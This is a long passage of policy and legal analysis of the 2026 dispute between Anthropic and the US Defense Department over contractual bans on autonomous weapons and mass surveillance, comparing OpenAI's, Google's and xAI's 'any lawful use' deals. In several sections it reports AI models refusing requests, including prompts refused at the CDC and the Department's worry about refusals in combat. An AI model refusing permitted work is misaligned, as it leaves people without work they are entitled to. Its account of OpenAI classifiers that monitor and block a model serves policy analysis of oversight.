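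Until that happens, Anthropic's ban is a stopgap. The OpenAI and Google employees took the same view in their brief, calling developers' limits on their systems a vital safeguard where public law is missing. It is debatable how much is missing from surveillance law. Either way, a contract with one developer is a small safeguard, since it cannot stop an agency from analysing the same records with another company's model.

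### The right not to sell

A company can also claim the right to turn down business, whether or not its reasons are good. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had never given any customer a model without a usage policy, and said that if it and the Department could not agree on terms, "then they should not work together". Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for businesses that intend to produce a public benefit as well as a profit. Its founders set it up to develop AI safely, and it argued in the California case that dropping the two limits would contradict that purpose.

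FIRE (2026), a free speech organisation, took the argument further in a brief it submitted with other groups to the California court. They argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, and what the company says about them. On that view, the First Amendment would make it harder for the government to force Anthropic to train Claude differently. The theory fits safeguards built into the model better than the two bans, which were promises in a contract.

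A developer would still have the right to decline however much the technology improved, but that doesn't make a refusal wise. Refusing also harms the customer more when no substitute is ready, and at the time Claude was the only model cleared for classified systems. Amodei's promise to keep supplying it during a handover partly addressed that problem.

### Rules that the developer cannot enforce

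All of these arguments supported a rule that existed only in a contract, and that Anthropic could not monitor or enforce. Its lawyers said the company lost access to Claude once a partner deployed it for military operations, and could influence the model's behaviour only before then.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), two scholars of computer science and law, doubt that AI developers' terms of use are enforceable in general. They warn policymakers not to assume such terms are enforceable before courts have tested them, and would prefer statutes that restrict the bad uses of AI. They think many terms deserve to fail because they discourage honest research and limit competition. Those reasons apply less to a few limits negotiated with a government department. But their argument for statutes still applies, because a statute could bind every supplier and agency, and would remain in force after a contract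 ended.

A contract term can still change behaviour without technical enforcement. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official who receives an improper request can point to the clause and refuse. The military usage policy also bound the partners whose platforms hosted Claude, which gave them their own reason not to build a forbidden system. If a whistleblower or news report exposed a breach, Anthropic would have grounds to complain or end the arrangement. These pressures would not stop an official determined to break the rule in secret, but they might well stop a programme that needed the cooperation of many contractors and lawyers.

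To enforce its limits more strongly, Anthropic would have needed to read classified prompts or keep a way to switch Claude off, and no defence ministry could comfortably accept either from a supplier. The company could hardly have assured the Department that it had no control over military operations while also promising the public that it would catch every violation. It chose to reassure the Department, so the red lines gave weaker protection than their name suggests.

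### The Department's own tests

Before the Department uses a model, the government puts it through several layers of testing, evaluation and approval. Anthropic cited this process to show that it could not slip a harmful change past its customer, but the process also supports the case against limits set by the developer. If government testers are good enough to catch sabotage, they might be good enough to judge whether Claude can safely guide a weapon. The Department also knows far more than any software company about how battles go wrong. Directive 3000.09 requires it to test autonomous weapons realistically, and most of them must pass a senior review.

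However, a review that can find sabotage does not necessarily establish that a model is reliable. It may find a hidden function in the software and still miss the unusual combination of smoke, jamming and an unfamiliar vehicle that makes the model choose the wrong target. The organisation that wants the weapon also controls the directive's safeguards, and can waive the senior review in urgent cases or rewrite the policy. The Department's tests also do not address whether mass surveillance is acceptable.

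Even if a buyer's testing programme were perfect, the seller could still apply a stricter standard to its own product. If an airline's engineers decided that a lorry tyre was strong enough for a small aircraft, the tyre maker could still refuse to sell it for that purpose, and the airline would look for another supplier. The Department's expertise gives it a stronger claim to decide what it buys than to decide what Anthropic must offer.

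### A performance standard instead of a ban

If the problem is unreliability, a reliability test seems like the natural solution. The two sides could have agreed to let Claude control a weapon once it met certain requirements, such as a maximum rate of misidentified targets and a proven ability to break off an attack when someone surrenders. Those requirements would have given engineers a goal. They would also have allowed for the possibility that machines will one day make fewer fatal mistakes than frightened, exhausted soldiers do, in which case a ban would lead to more deaths.

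Anthropic's experience gives some support to this objection. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei admitted that the company's voluntary safety rules had often proved too rigid, drawing lines that seemed important at the time but "silly in retrospect". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified outside testers check powerful models before release, as aviation authorities check aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research, but not the reliability of models that guide weapons, for which Anthropic's contract relied on a ban.

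A useful standard would have been hard to write during the roughly six months of talks, because rare failures take a great deal of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system makes a fatal error less than once in 10,000 attacks, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a fatal error. The trials also have to resemble the war the weapon will be used in, and an enemy will look for situations that the testers did not try. Until someone has built and run such tests, a ban is the more cautious choice. Amodei's offer of joint research could have been a first step towards them, but he did not specify in his statement what result would have led Anthropic to lift the ban. Doing so would have made it easier to believe that the ban was temporary.

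A reliability standard would also not settle who commands the weapons, since a drone army could pass every accuracy test and still be controlled by one person. It would not limit surveillance either, because a system that profiled every American without error would meet the standard, and that is the system Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

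## The Pentagon's case for any lawful use

The Defense Department argued that the limits on its use of AI should come from the law and its own policies, and that a supplier should not add more by contract. Emil Michael, who took over the Department's AI portfolio in August 2025, made most of this case in public, some of it while still negotiating with Anthropic.

### The strategy memo of 9 January 2026

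The Department of War (2026) set out the policy in a six-page memo from Hegseth. It was one of three coordinated memos issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. Hegseth ordered the Department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to lead this effort. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare could plausibly have hindered Swarm Forge and Agent Network.

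The "any lawful use" clause appears near the end, in a section on "Responsible AI" with a heading that favours "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". There Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, which he associated with diversity programmes. Separately, he wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put the clause into every contract for AI services. Tuning affects how a model answers, whereas a usage policy limits what a customer may do with it. Treating them together made Anthropic's bans look ideological, although the company defended its weapons ban mainly on engineering grounds.

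Hegseth wanted to move quickly mainly because he expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. Commercial models were improving so fast that he did not want troops working with months-old versions. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Michael also thought the Department had a lot of catching up to do. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports his view that it had historically deployed too little AI. A standard clause saves time because the Department does not have to negotiate what each supplier's models may do. By Michael's account, the talks with Anthropic took three months.

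Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour follows the intentions of the people who train and use it. Anthropic had made the opposite judgment about autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not estimate either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the task. Poor alignment wastes an officer's time when a model is summarising maintenance reports, but it could kill friendly troops when the model is guiding a weapon.

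### Who answers for the use of force

In February, during the talks, Michael told reporters that it was "not democratic" for a company to set policies beyond what Congress had passed. He said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies work out how to apply them. Americans who dislike how their forces use AI can vote against the president, and Congress can question the defense secretary or cut his budget, but neither has comparable power over Dario Amodei.

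The argument is also about blame. If a base is overrun because its commander could not use a tool that the law allowed, the commander and the defense secretary have to explain the deaths, not the supplier that forbade the use. The White House's summary of the June memorandum on AI in national security, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. A contract blurs those lines if it gives a company some of the authority but none of the responsibility.

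The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, supported the Department in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued that a company cannot sell itself as indispensable to American power and then decide when the country may use its technology in its own defence. Thayer (2026) made the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, after the California ruling in August. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He added that a supplier's power to withhold or condition access can create an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. By Thayer's account, the institute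 filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

"Veto" is a strong word for what Anthropic had. Someone with a veto can review a particular decision and stop it. The two bans were general rules the Department knew about in advance, and Anthropic could neither see an operation nor halt one. The word would fit much better if commanders had to ask the company's permission case by case, so Michael's claim about telephone calls matters a lot to his argument.

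Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to supply the military without conditions. The "any lawful use" clause came from Hegseth's memo, and an elected government is entitled to set such a purchasing policy. A supplier that declines the terms does not overrule anyone, as long as the government can do without the product or buy elsewhere.

### Laws and policies already in force

Michael thought the existing rules were sufficient. He pointed to "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and to years-old Department regulations on autonomy. According to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), a senior Pentagon official said the Department had to follow US law whatever Anthropic's policy required. On this view, a supplier's ban is redundant if the use is already illegal, and otherwise it substitutes the company's judgment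 for that of lawmakers.

Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with the technology, and how far that is true of the statutes is a separate dispute. But Michael's argument has a gap even if the statutes are perfect, because the contract term is "any *lawful* use". Directive 3000.09 is a Department policy, and a use of AI that broke it could still be lawful. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) made a similar criticism. It took the clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, with no higher standard for autonomy. Hegseth had not rescinded the Department's stated preference for human control, so commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it.

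The January memo makes the Department's policies look less permanent than Michael suggested. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" slow the adoption of AI. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under Michael's office, that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also ordered a review to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether he meant the board to be able to waive it. Still, Michael was asking Anthropic to rely on rules that his superiors could relax without asking Congress.

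### Why the Department would not write the bans down

On 26 February, the day Amodei refused the Department's terms, its spokesman Sean Parnell denied that it wanted either of the forbidden uses. According to Futurism, he wrote that the Department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), published on 6 March, Michael said that domestic surveillance was "not our business" but a matter for the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security.

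If that was so, the Department still had reasons not to put it in a contract, and one was precedent. Parnell wrote in the same statement that the Department would not let any company dictate terms to it. Accepting one supplier's two bans would have made it harder to refuse another supplier's five, even if the Department never wanted to do anything on either list.

The two sides also meant different things by the same words. Michael openly wanted some autonomous weapons, and gave the example of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would be partly space-based. He said an interceptor in orbit might have 90 seconds to hit a missile, and software would have to tell the missile from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire. Such a system could fit Parnell's statement because people would design it, deploy it and switch it on, even though it would select and attack targets without a human decision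 on each one.

The Department could sincerely deny any interest in mass surveillance and still want to do something that Anthropic would have called mass surveillance. Amodei feared that the government would buy commercial data and use AI to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Michael found this objection absurd coming from an AI company. "You guys scrape the internet at mass scale, but I can't do that?" he said. Pirate Wires reported that the Department uses commercially obtained data to build better intelligence profiles and to adapt its AI systems.

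A written ban would have forced the Department to settle these definitions, possibly in a way that ruled out things it wanted. This explains the refusal better than bad faith does, but it also shows why Anthropic had reason not to accept a spokesman's assurance. A statement on social media does not bind the next defense secretary or define where profiling ends and mass surveillance begins.

### Exceptions and the telephone call

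Michael told Pirate Wires that when he read the Department's contract with Anthropic, he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He said it belonged with an insurance company. Breaking Defense quoted similar wording from Anthropic's usage policies, which forbade using Claude to design weapons or to track people without their consent, including for "battlefield management applications". The consent requirement would in practice rule out tracking enemy soldiers.

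But by January the policy for military users was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and during the talks Anthropic agreed to drop nearly every restriction except the two bans. Michael's complaint about planning strikes is a fair criticism of the terms he found when he arrived, but not of those on offer when the talks broke down.

Michael said he tested Anthropic's position with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while its troops are asleep. People couldn't fight off that many, but an AI system could destroy them with a laser. Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic thought this might also be an exception, but wanted him to "just call me every time something happens".

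Anthropic told Albergotti that this account was "patently false" and that every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exemption for missile defence. Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

Accounts from the government's side differ in detail. In a court declaration of 24 March, Michael placed the remark at a meeting on 4 December, and Albergotti's sources also put it in early December. But a defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the conversation took place in January and concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile. There may have been two conversations, or one that people remembered differently.

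The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had the two sides' emails and draft contract language, found no evidence in the record that Anthropic wanted to approve operations. Michael had claimed this in his risk memo of 2 March, but he cited the December meeting as his basis only three weeks later, in the lawsuit. Someone at Anthropic quite possibly said "call us" in answer to a hypothetical question, but there is little evidence that the company ever made calling a condition of the contract. By 24 February, Amodei was telling Hegseth directly that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

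Michael's wider objection to exceptions holds even if he was wrong about the call. He told SecurityWeek that he could not predict everything the Department might use AI for over the next 20 years. The senior official quoted by Albergotti made the same point about combat: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." A list of permitted cases will always omit attacks that nobody foresaw, and the enemy will look for those gaps.

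An exemption does not have to name each scenario, though. Under the Department's own directive, supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles do not need senior review, and the directive does not list every type of missile. A contract could have similarly exempted defence against incoming weapons. Michael had rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and he could reasonably object that the deputy secretary can waive the directive's review in an emergency, whereas waiving a contract term would have required Anthropic's agreement.

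### Hesitation and refusal in combat

Neither ban had a clear boundary. An intelligence officer might wonder whether analysing the phone records of 10,000 people near a base counts as "mass" surveillance if some of them are Americans. A commander might not know whether using a drone that picks its own target within a small, defined area counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Asking a lawyer takes time, and a cautious officer may not use the tool at all.

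Officers already have to decide whether an attack is lawful, and this can also cause delay. It can be just as hard as deciding whether a contract allows the use. No contract can remove the legal question, but the bans added a second one. Lawyers could have settled many of the doubtful cases in advance, when the Department decided which tasks to give Claude, but not all of them.

Michael also worried that the software itself would refuse a request in combat. He told Pirate Wires that after the Venezuela raid Anthropic had implied it might withdraw Claude or add a guardrail if it disliked how the military used the model. Anthropic denied this account as well. The court found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Department's systems.

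Under an "any lawful use" clause, a model might still refuse a request because of how Anthropic had trained it, since amending a contract does not change the model's training. To reduce refusals, the Department would need a differently trained model and tests covering its intended tasks. Michael seemed to recognise this in February when he said, "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications." Such tuning is engineering work, and Anthropic had already done some of it in building Claude Gov.

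### Rules that spread through contractors

The Department used Claude largely through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's and Amazon's. Those partners had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so a partner's agreement with Anthropic could limit how officers used a system that the Department had bought only from the partner. Contractors also built Claude into their products or used it to write them.

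Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" because products they already sold to the government included work that Anthropic's models had helped produce. The associations were objecting to the government's ban, not Anthropic's rules, but their members' difficulty shows how hard it can be to trace one supplier's product through a military system.

The problem grows with the number of suppliers. Suppose a targeting system uses one company's model to read intercepts, a second company's to study images and a third company's to draft plans. If each company has its own usage policy, the officers running the system must work out which rules apply to each step. They may end up following the strictest rule at every step. A standard clause avoids this, which is perhaps the most practical reason for having one.

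The Department may not have needed to exclude Anthropic from the whole supply chain. It could have required its main contractors to deliver systems whose components all came with "any lawful use" terms. The government argued in court that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. The judge replied that Michael's memo had not raised this concern, and that existing rules already appeared to cover risky subcontractors. Hegseth's January memo offered another remedy by requiring modular systems in which the Department can quickly replace one component with another, which makes the rules of any one model's supplier matter less.

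### Rivals without such limits

Hegseth described the competition as an "AI arms race". Finviz reported that Michael mentioned drone swarms and underwater vehicles among the systems the US military was exploring, as China was investing heavily in similar technology. Defense One, though critical of the memo, agreed that Russia and China were speeding up their adoption of AI.

The argument is that a country may lose battles if it gives up weapons that can attack without human approval while its rivals build them, and that its restraint will not protect civilians who live where its rivals win. For example, an American drone that must wait for approval cannot attack if an enemy jams its radio link, a problem that enemy drones avoid if they need no approval.

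This is a serious argument about weapons, but it does not justify surveillance at home, because profiling Americans would not help the Navy against a Chinese submarine. Even weapons provide an advantage only if they work. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, so he and Michael disagreed mainly about when the models would be good enough and who should decide that.

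Michael also argued that an autonomous response could sometimes carry less operational risk than a human one. That is very plausible when a missile is crossing an empty sky and no person could react in time, but less plausible when a drone is choosing among people in a town, where a slower decision might be better. His most persuasive examples were defences against missiles and drones, and by his own account Anthropic was willing to make exceptions for those.

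### Conditions of sale, other suppliers and the handover

Armed forces buy a lot of software under licences that limit copying, modification or the number of users, so Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that conditions of sale are normal. The Department can answer that such licences protect the seller's property without restricting which missions an army may carry out. Anthropic's bans were unusual in that respect, but the Department had already worked under them for two years, according to the California court, while giving the company high security clearances and consistent praise.

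Michael blamed the original terms on Biden administration officials who had been "asleep at the wheel". A new administration is entitled to want different terms, but the Department signed its own agreement with Anthropic, including both bans, six months into Trump's second term.

The Department could also have bought from someone else. The court called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Hegseth had boasted to Amodei of his many other suppliers. On 24 February the official who spoke to Albergotti said that xAI had already agreed to supply Grok for classified work and that other companies were close to agreements. Thayer also conceded that a company may decline the government's business. The arguments for "any lawful use" are good reasons to prefer a supplier that accepts the clause, but much weaker reasons to force it on one that does not.

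Changing suppliers took months, however, and in the meantime the military depended on a company whose terms it had rejected. Amodei's offer to help with the handover reduced the risk of a sudden loss of service. He did not offer to lift the two bans during those months, so a commander who needed a banned use would have had to manage without Claude. It is hard to judge how much harm that would have done, because the missile and drone attacks Michael described were hypothetical. In court, the government cited two real incidents. Claude had refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had asked a question about a military operation. Neither ban had caused the refusals or stopped the operation.

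## The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

Several of Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. The best documented case is OpenAI, which announced its agreement on 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. OpenAI objected to much the same uses as Anthropic, but it did not insist on keeping its own bans in the contract. It planned to prevent those uses through technical safeguards, its own staff, and references to existing law and policy.

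It is hard to judge how well this protects anyone, because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. When The Intercept (2026) asked in March for specific wording, the company sent links to earlier statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Anthropic's contract had no equivalent of the third.

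The model runs only in the cloud, so it stays in data centres and military users reach it over a network. OpenAI does not supply copies for "edge" devices, such as the computer aboard a drone. It also runs what it calls a safety stack. This includes classifiers, which are smaller programs that monitor the main model and can block some of what it does. OpenAI said it has full discretion over the safety stack and can update the classifiers.

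OpenAI employees with security clearances help the Department use the model, and the company described its safety researchers as "in the loop". They do not approve attacks, although in military use the phrase usually refers to people who do. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) quotes Altman telling his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Under contract papers obtained by The Intercept (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026), the engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run wars. Their job is also to make the system useful, so an engineer who spots a misuse there may have to report the officers he was sent to help.

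OpenAI argued that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because the model would have to run on the weapon. That argument is good for a small drone that must keep flying when an enemy jams its radio, but weaker for weapons with a dependable connection. A model in a data centre could choose targets and transmit them to a group of drones, or control interceptors at a base on the same network.

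Even so, OpenAI described having far more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose monitoring tool could not block a request. OpenAI complained that other developers relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, which fairly described Anthropic's position. The Pentagon's choice looks odd because it rejected Anthropic for supposedly wanting a veto, then signed with OpenAI, whose filters might stop a request in the middle of an operation.

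The Department may have expected lawful uses to take priority over the filters. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use. She reads Hegseth's January memo as favouring the lawful use, because he ordered the Department to use models free of such constraints. Altman told his staff he hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He assumed a competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Department wanted.

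Some evidence suggests that the Department wanted fewer refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document that sought "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract with the same version number as that document. OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft and that it had made the Department remove the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then retracted this within hours. OpenAI may well be right about the final text, but by its own account the Department proposed the phrase.

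The contract language OpenAI published does not include its control over the safety stack. The clause may be in the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out entirely before releasing the 27 February amendment to The Intercept.

### The original clauses

The main term lets the Department use the model "for all lawful purposes". Most of the limits that follow forbid only what law or policy already forbids.

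Under the weapons clause, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The clause therefore depends on policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the Department approved a drone that hunts tanks by itself, the clause would probably not stop OpenAI's model from directing it, but Anthropic's ban would have. The clause on other high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way, because it covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

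The contract also calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. This is a useful safeguard, but the directive already requires it.

In intelligence work, the Department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. The original text also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This limit is narrow, because it arguably allows a large surveillance programme that has a few internal rules. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the reference to private information also left open the use of location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Another clause bars use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it.

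Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, described the published excerpt as a clause allowing all lawful use, followed by "window dressing". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

### "Safety theater" and the March amendment

Amodei had been harsher in the memo that leaked on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he sent it to more than 2,000 employees and called the deal "80% safety theater", meaning that most of its safeguards were for show. He accused OpenAI of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing abuse, according to TechRadar. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies".

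According to Fortune (2026), Amodei apparently wrote the memo within hours of the deal, so he was criticising its first version. He was also attacking a competitor that had just gained from his company's exclusion. Several people who broadly sympathised with Anthropic objected to the memo, and he apologised for its tone. The charge fits the weapons clause well, but it fits the safety stack badly if the stack works as OpenAI described.

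OpenAI defended its agreement as having more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's". It said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal. It had asked the government to offer these terms to every developer, and it opposed the supply chain risk label.

Many employees and customers were unconvinced. Tillipman reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that a boycott of ChatGPT helped Claude reach first place in Apple's App Store. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. Altman answered questions on X and went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract. He told his staff that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal on a Friday, and that it "looked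 opportunistic and sloppy".

On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published an additional clause under which the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Department also said it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said the first version had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new kinds of legal surveillance.

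On a natural reading, the new clause is stricter than the law, which lets agencies buy such data without a warrant. It is the clearest case of the Department accepting such a limit. According to one anonymous source, purchased data was also the last obstacle in the talks with Anthropic. If so, the Department conceded to OpenAI on Monday much of what it had refused Anthropic on Friday. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". It is at least as likely that the Department found it harder to refuse once it needed OpenAI to replace Claude.

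The wording still leaves gaps. Tillipman notes that the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the government could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap. For example, an analyst might search purchased phone locations for a foreign spy's contacts, and the model might build profiles of 5,000 Americans who passed through the same station. The analyst could then say he never intended to watch them.

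OpenAI also announced that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement, but it did not publish a clause saying so. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that the company had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command at the time. The contract does not contradict the announcement, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But the same officer has often led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and the exclusion would have little effect if Cyber Command staff could easily run searches for the NSA.

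The amendment did not change the weapons clause.

### If the law or policy changes

OpenAI said its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen its limits. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published text does not achieve this. Parties who want a contract to keep following old law usually include a "freezing clause", and the excerpts contain none. The closest precedent they cite is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which concerned savings banks that had agreed to comply with applicable laws. By their account, the Supreme Court read "applicable laws" to mean the law as it changed over time.

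Some of their other precedents are less relevant. In a 1911 case, a couple lost their free lifetime railway passes because Congress had banned them. The case shows that a contract cannot override a new prohibition, but critics of OpenAI's deal fear that the rules will become looser. The Department could promise to keep following the stricter rules without breaking the looser ones, but it made no such promise about human control in the published text.

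The contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 only in the sentence about testing. OpenAI could argue that this holds the Department to the 2023 testing rules. The human-control clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, and in June President Trump ordered the Department to update the directive. If a new version let drones attack with less human judgment, the weapons clause would probably become looser too. The main barriers left would then be OpenAI's filters and its refusal to put models on weapons.

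OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. By then, as Tillipman points out, the forbidden use would already have happened, and a legal dispute could take months or years. Much of the reporting suggests that these deals are "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules, which give a company only the remedies it has negotiated. The government had also threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, so OpenAI could not be sure it would be free to end its own contract.

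The table compares the two companies' terms. As Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out, neither company has published its whole contract. The Anthropic column is therefore based on the company's public statements and the court record.

| | Anthropic's position in February | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful use, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
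| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Other decisions | No separate ban | No high-stakes decisions that already need human approval |
| Technical control | Could not see prompts or block requests | Cloud only, with filters that OpenAI runs |
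| If policy loosens | Bans stay the same | Weapons clause probably loosens too |

OpenAI's public summaries describe a stricter limit on weapons use than its published clause sets. In September, its spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement allows no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the published clause includes an important condition. The redacted pages may contain an unconditional ban, but OpenAI has not published one.

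### Google's agreement

On 28 April, The Information reported that Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters could not verify the report, but a Google spokesperson told The Information that the company had amended its existing contract.

Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The wording on weapons includes selecting targets, so it covers some decision-support work that Anthropic allowed. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and "appropriate" is as vague here as in Directive 3000.09. The oversight condition may even apply to surveillance, in which case the agreement would allow domestic mass surveillance with human oversight. The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful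 government decisions.

Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI said it kept full discretion over its own. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard if it prevented a lawful use. He also found no guarantee in Google's terms like the one against domestic surveillance in OpenAI's contract. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

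Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. It had advanced in the contest but pulled out on 11 February, citing a lack of resources. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google seems to have distinguished between building a weapon system and supplying a general model that others could use in one. That distinction keeps its engineers from working on weapons, but it does not limit what the military does with Gemini, Google's model.

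### xAI and the eight agreements of 1 May

By 23 February, before the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply Grok for classified systems. Nolan reports that xAI accepted "all lawful use". Little else is known about its terms. The xAI and Google documents that The Intercept had obtained by September contained no section on oversight, but the government had not yet released the two companies' contracts for classified networks.

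On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use". The companies were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts.

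Michael said that the new group included suppliers of open-source models. OpenAI's approach would not work well for such models. A developer that hosts its own model can run filters around it, but the Department could run its own copy of an open model and change it as it liked, so the developer would have no safety stack to control.

In DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, welcomed the wider choice of models. She argued that users who compare several models learn more quickly that the systems differ and make mistakes. Having more suppliers also makes each one easier to replace, so a company that objects to a use of its model has less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February.

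The companies can still influence the Department by advising it. Under their 2025 contracts, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to forecast the risks from new models and to join simulated exercises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products. The Department can also lawfully ignore advice, unlike a contract term.

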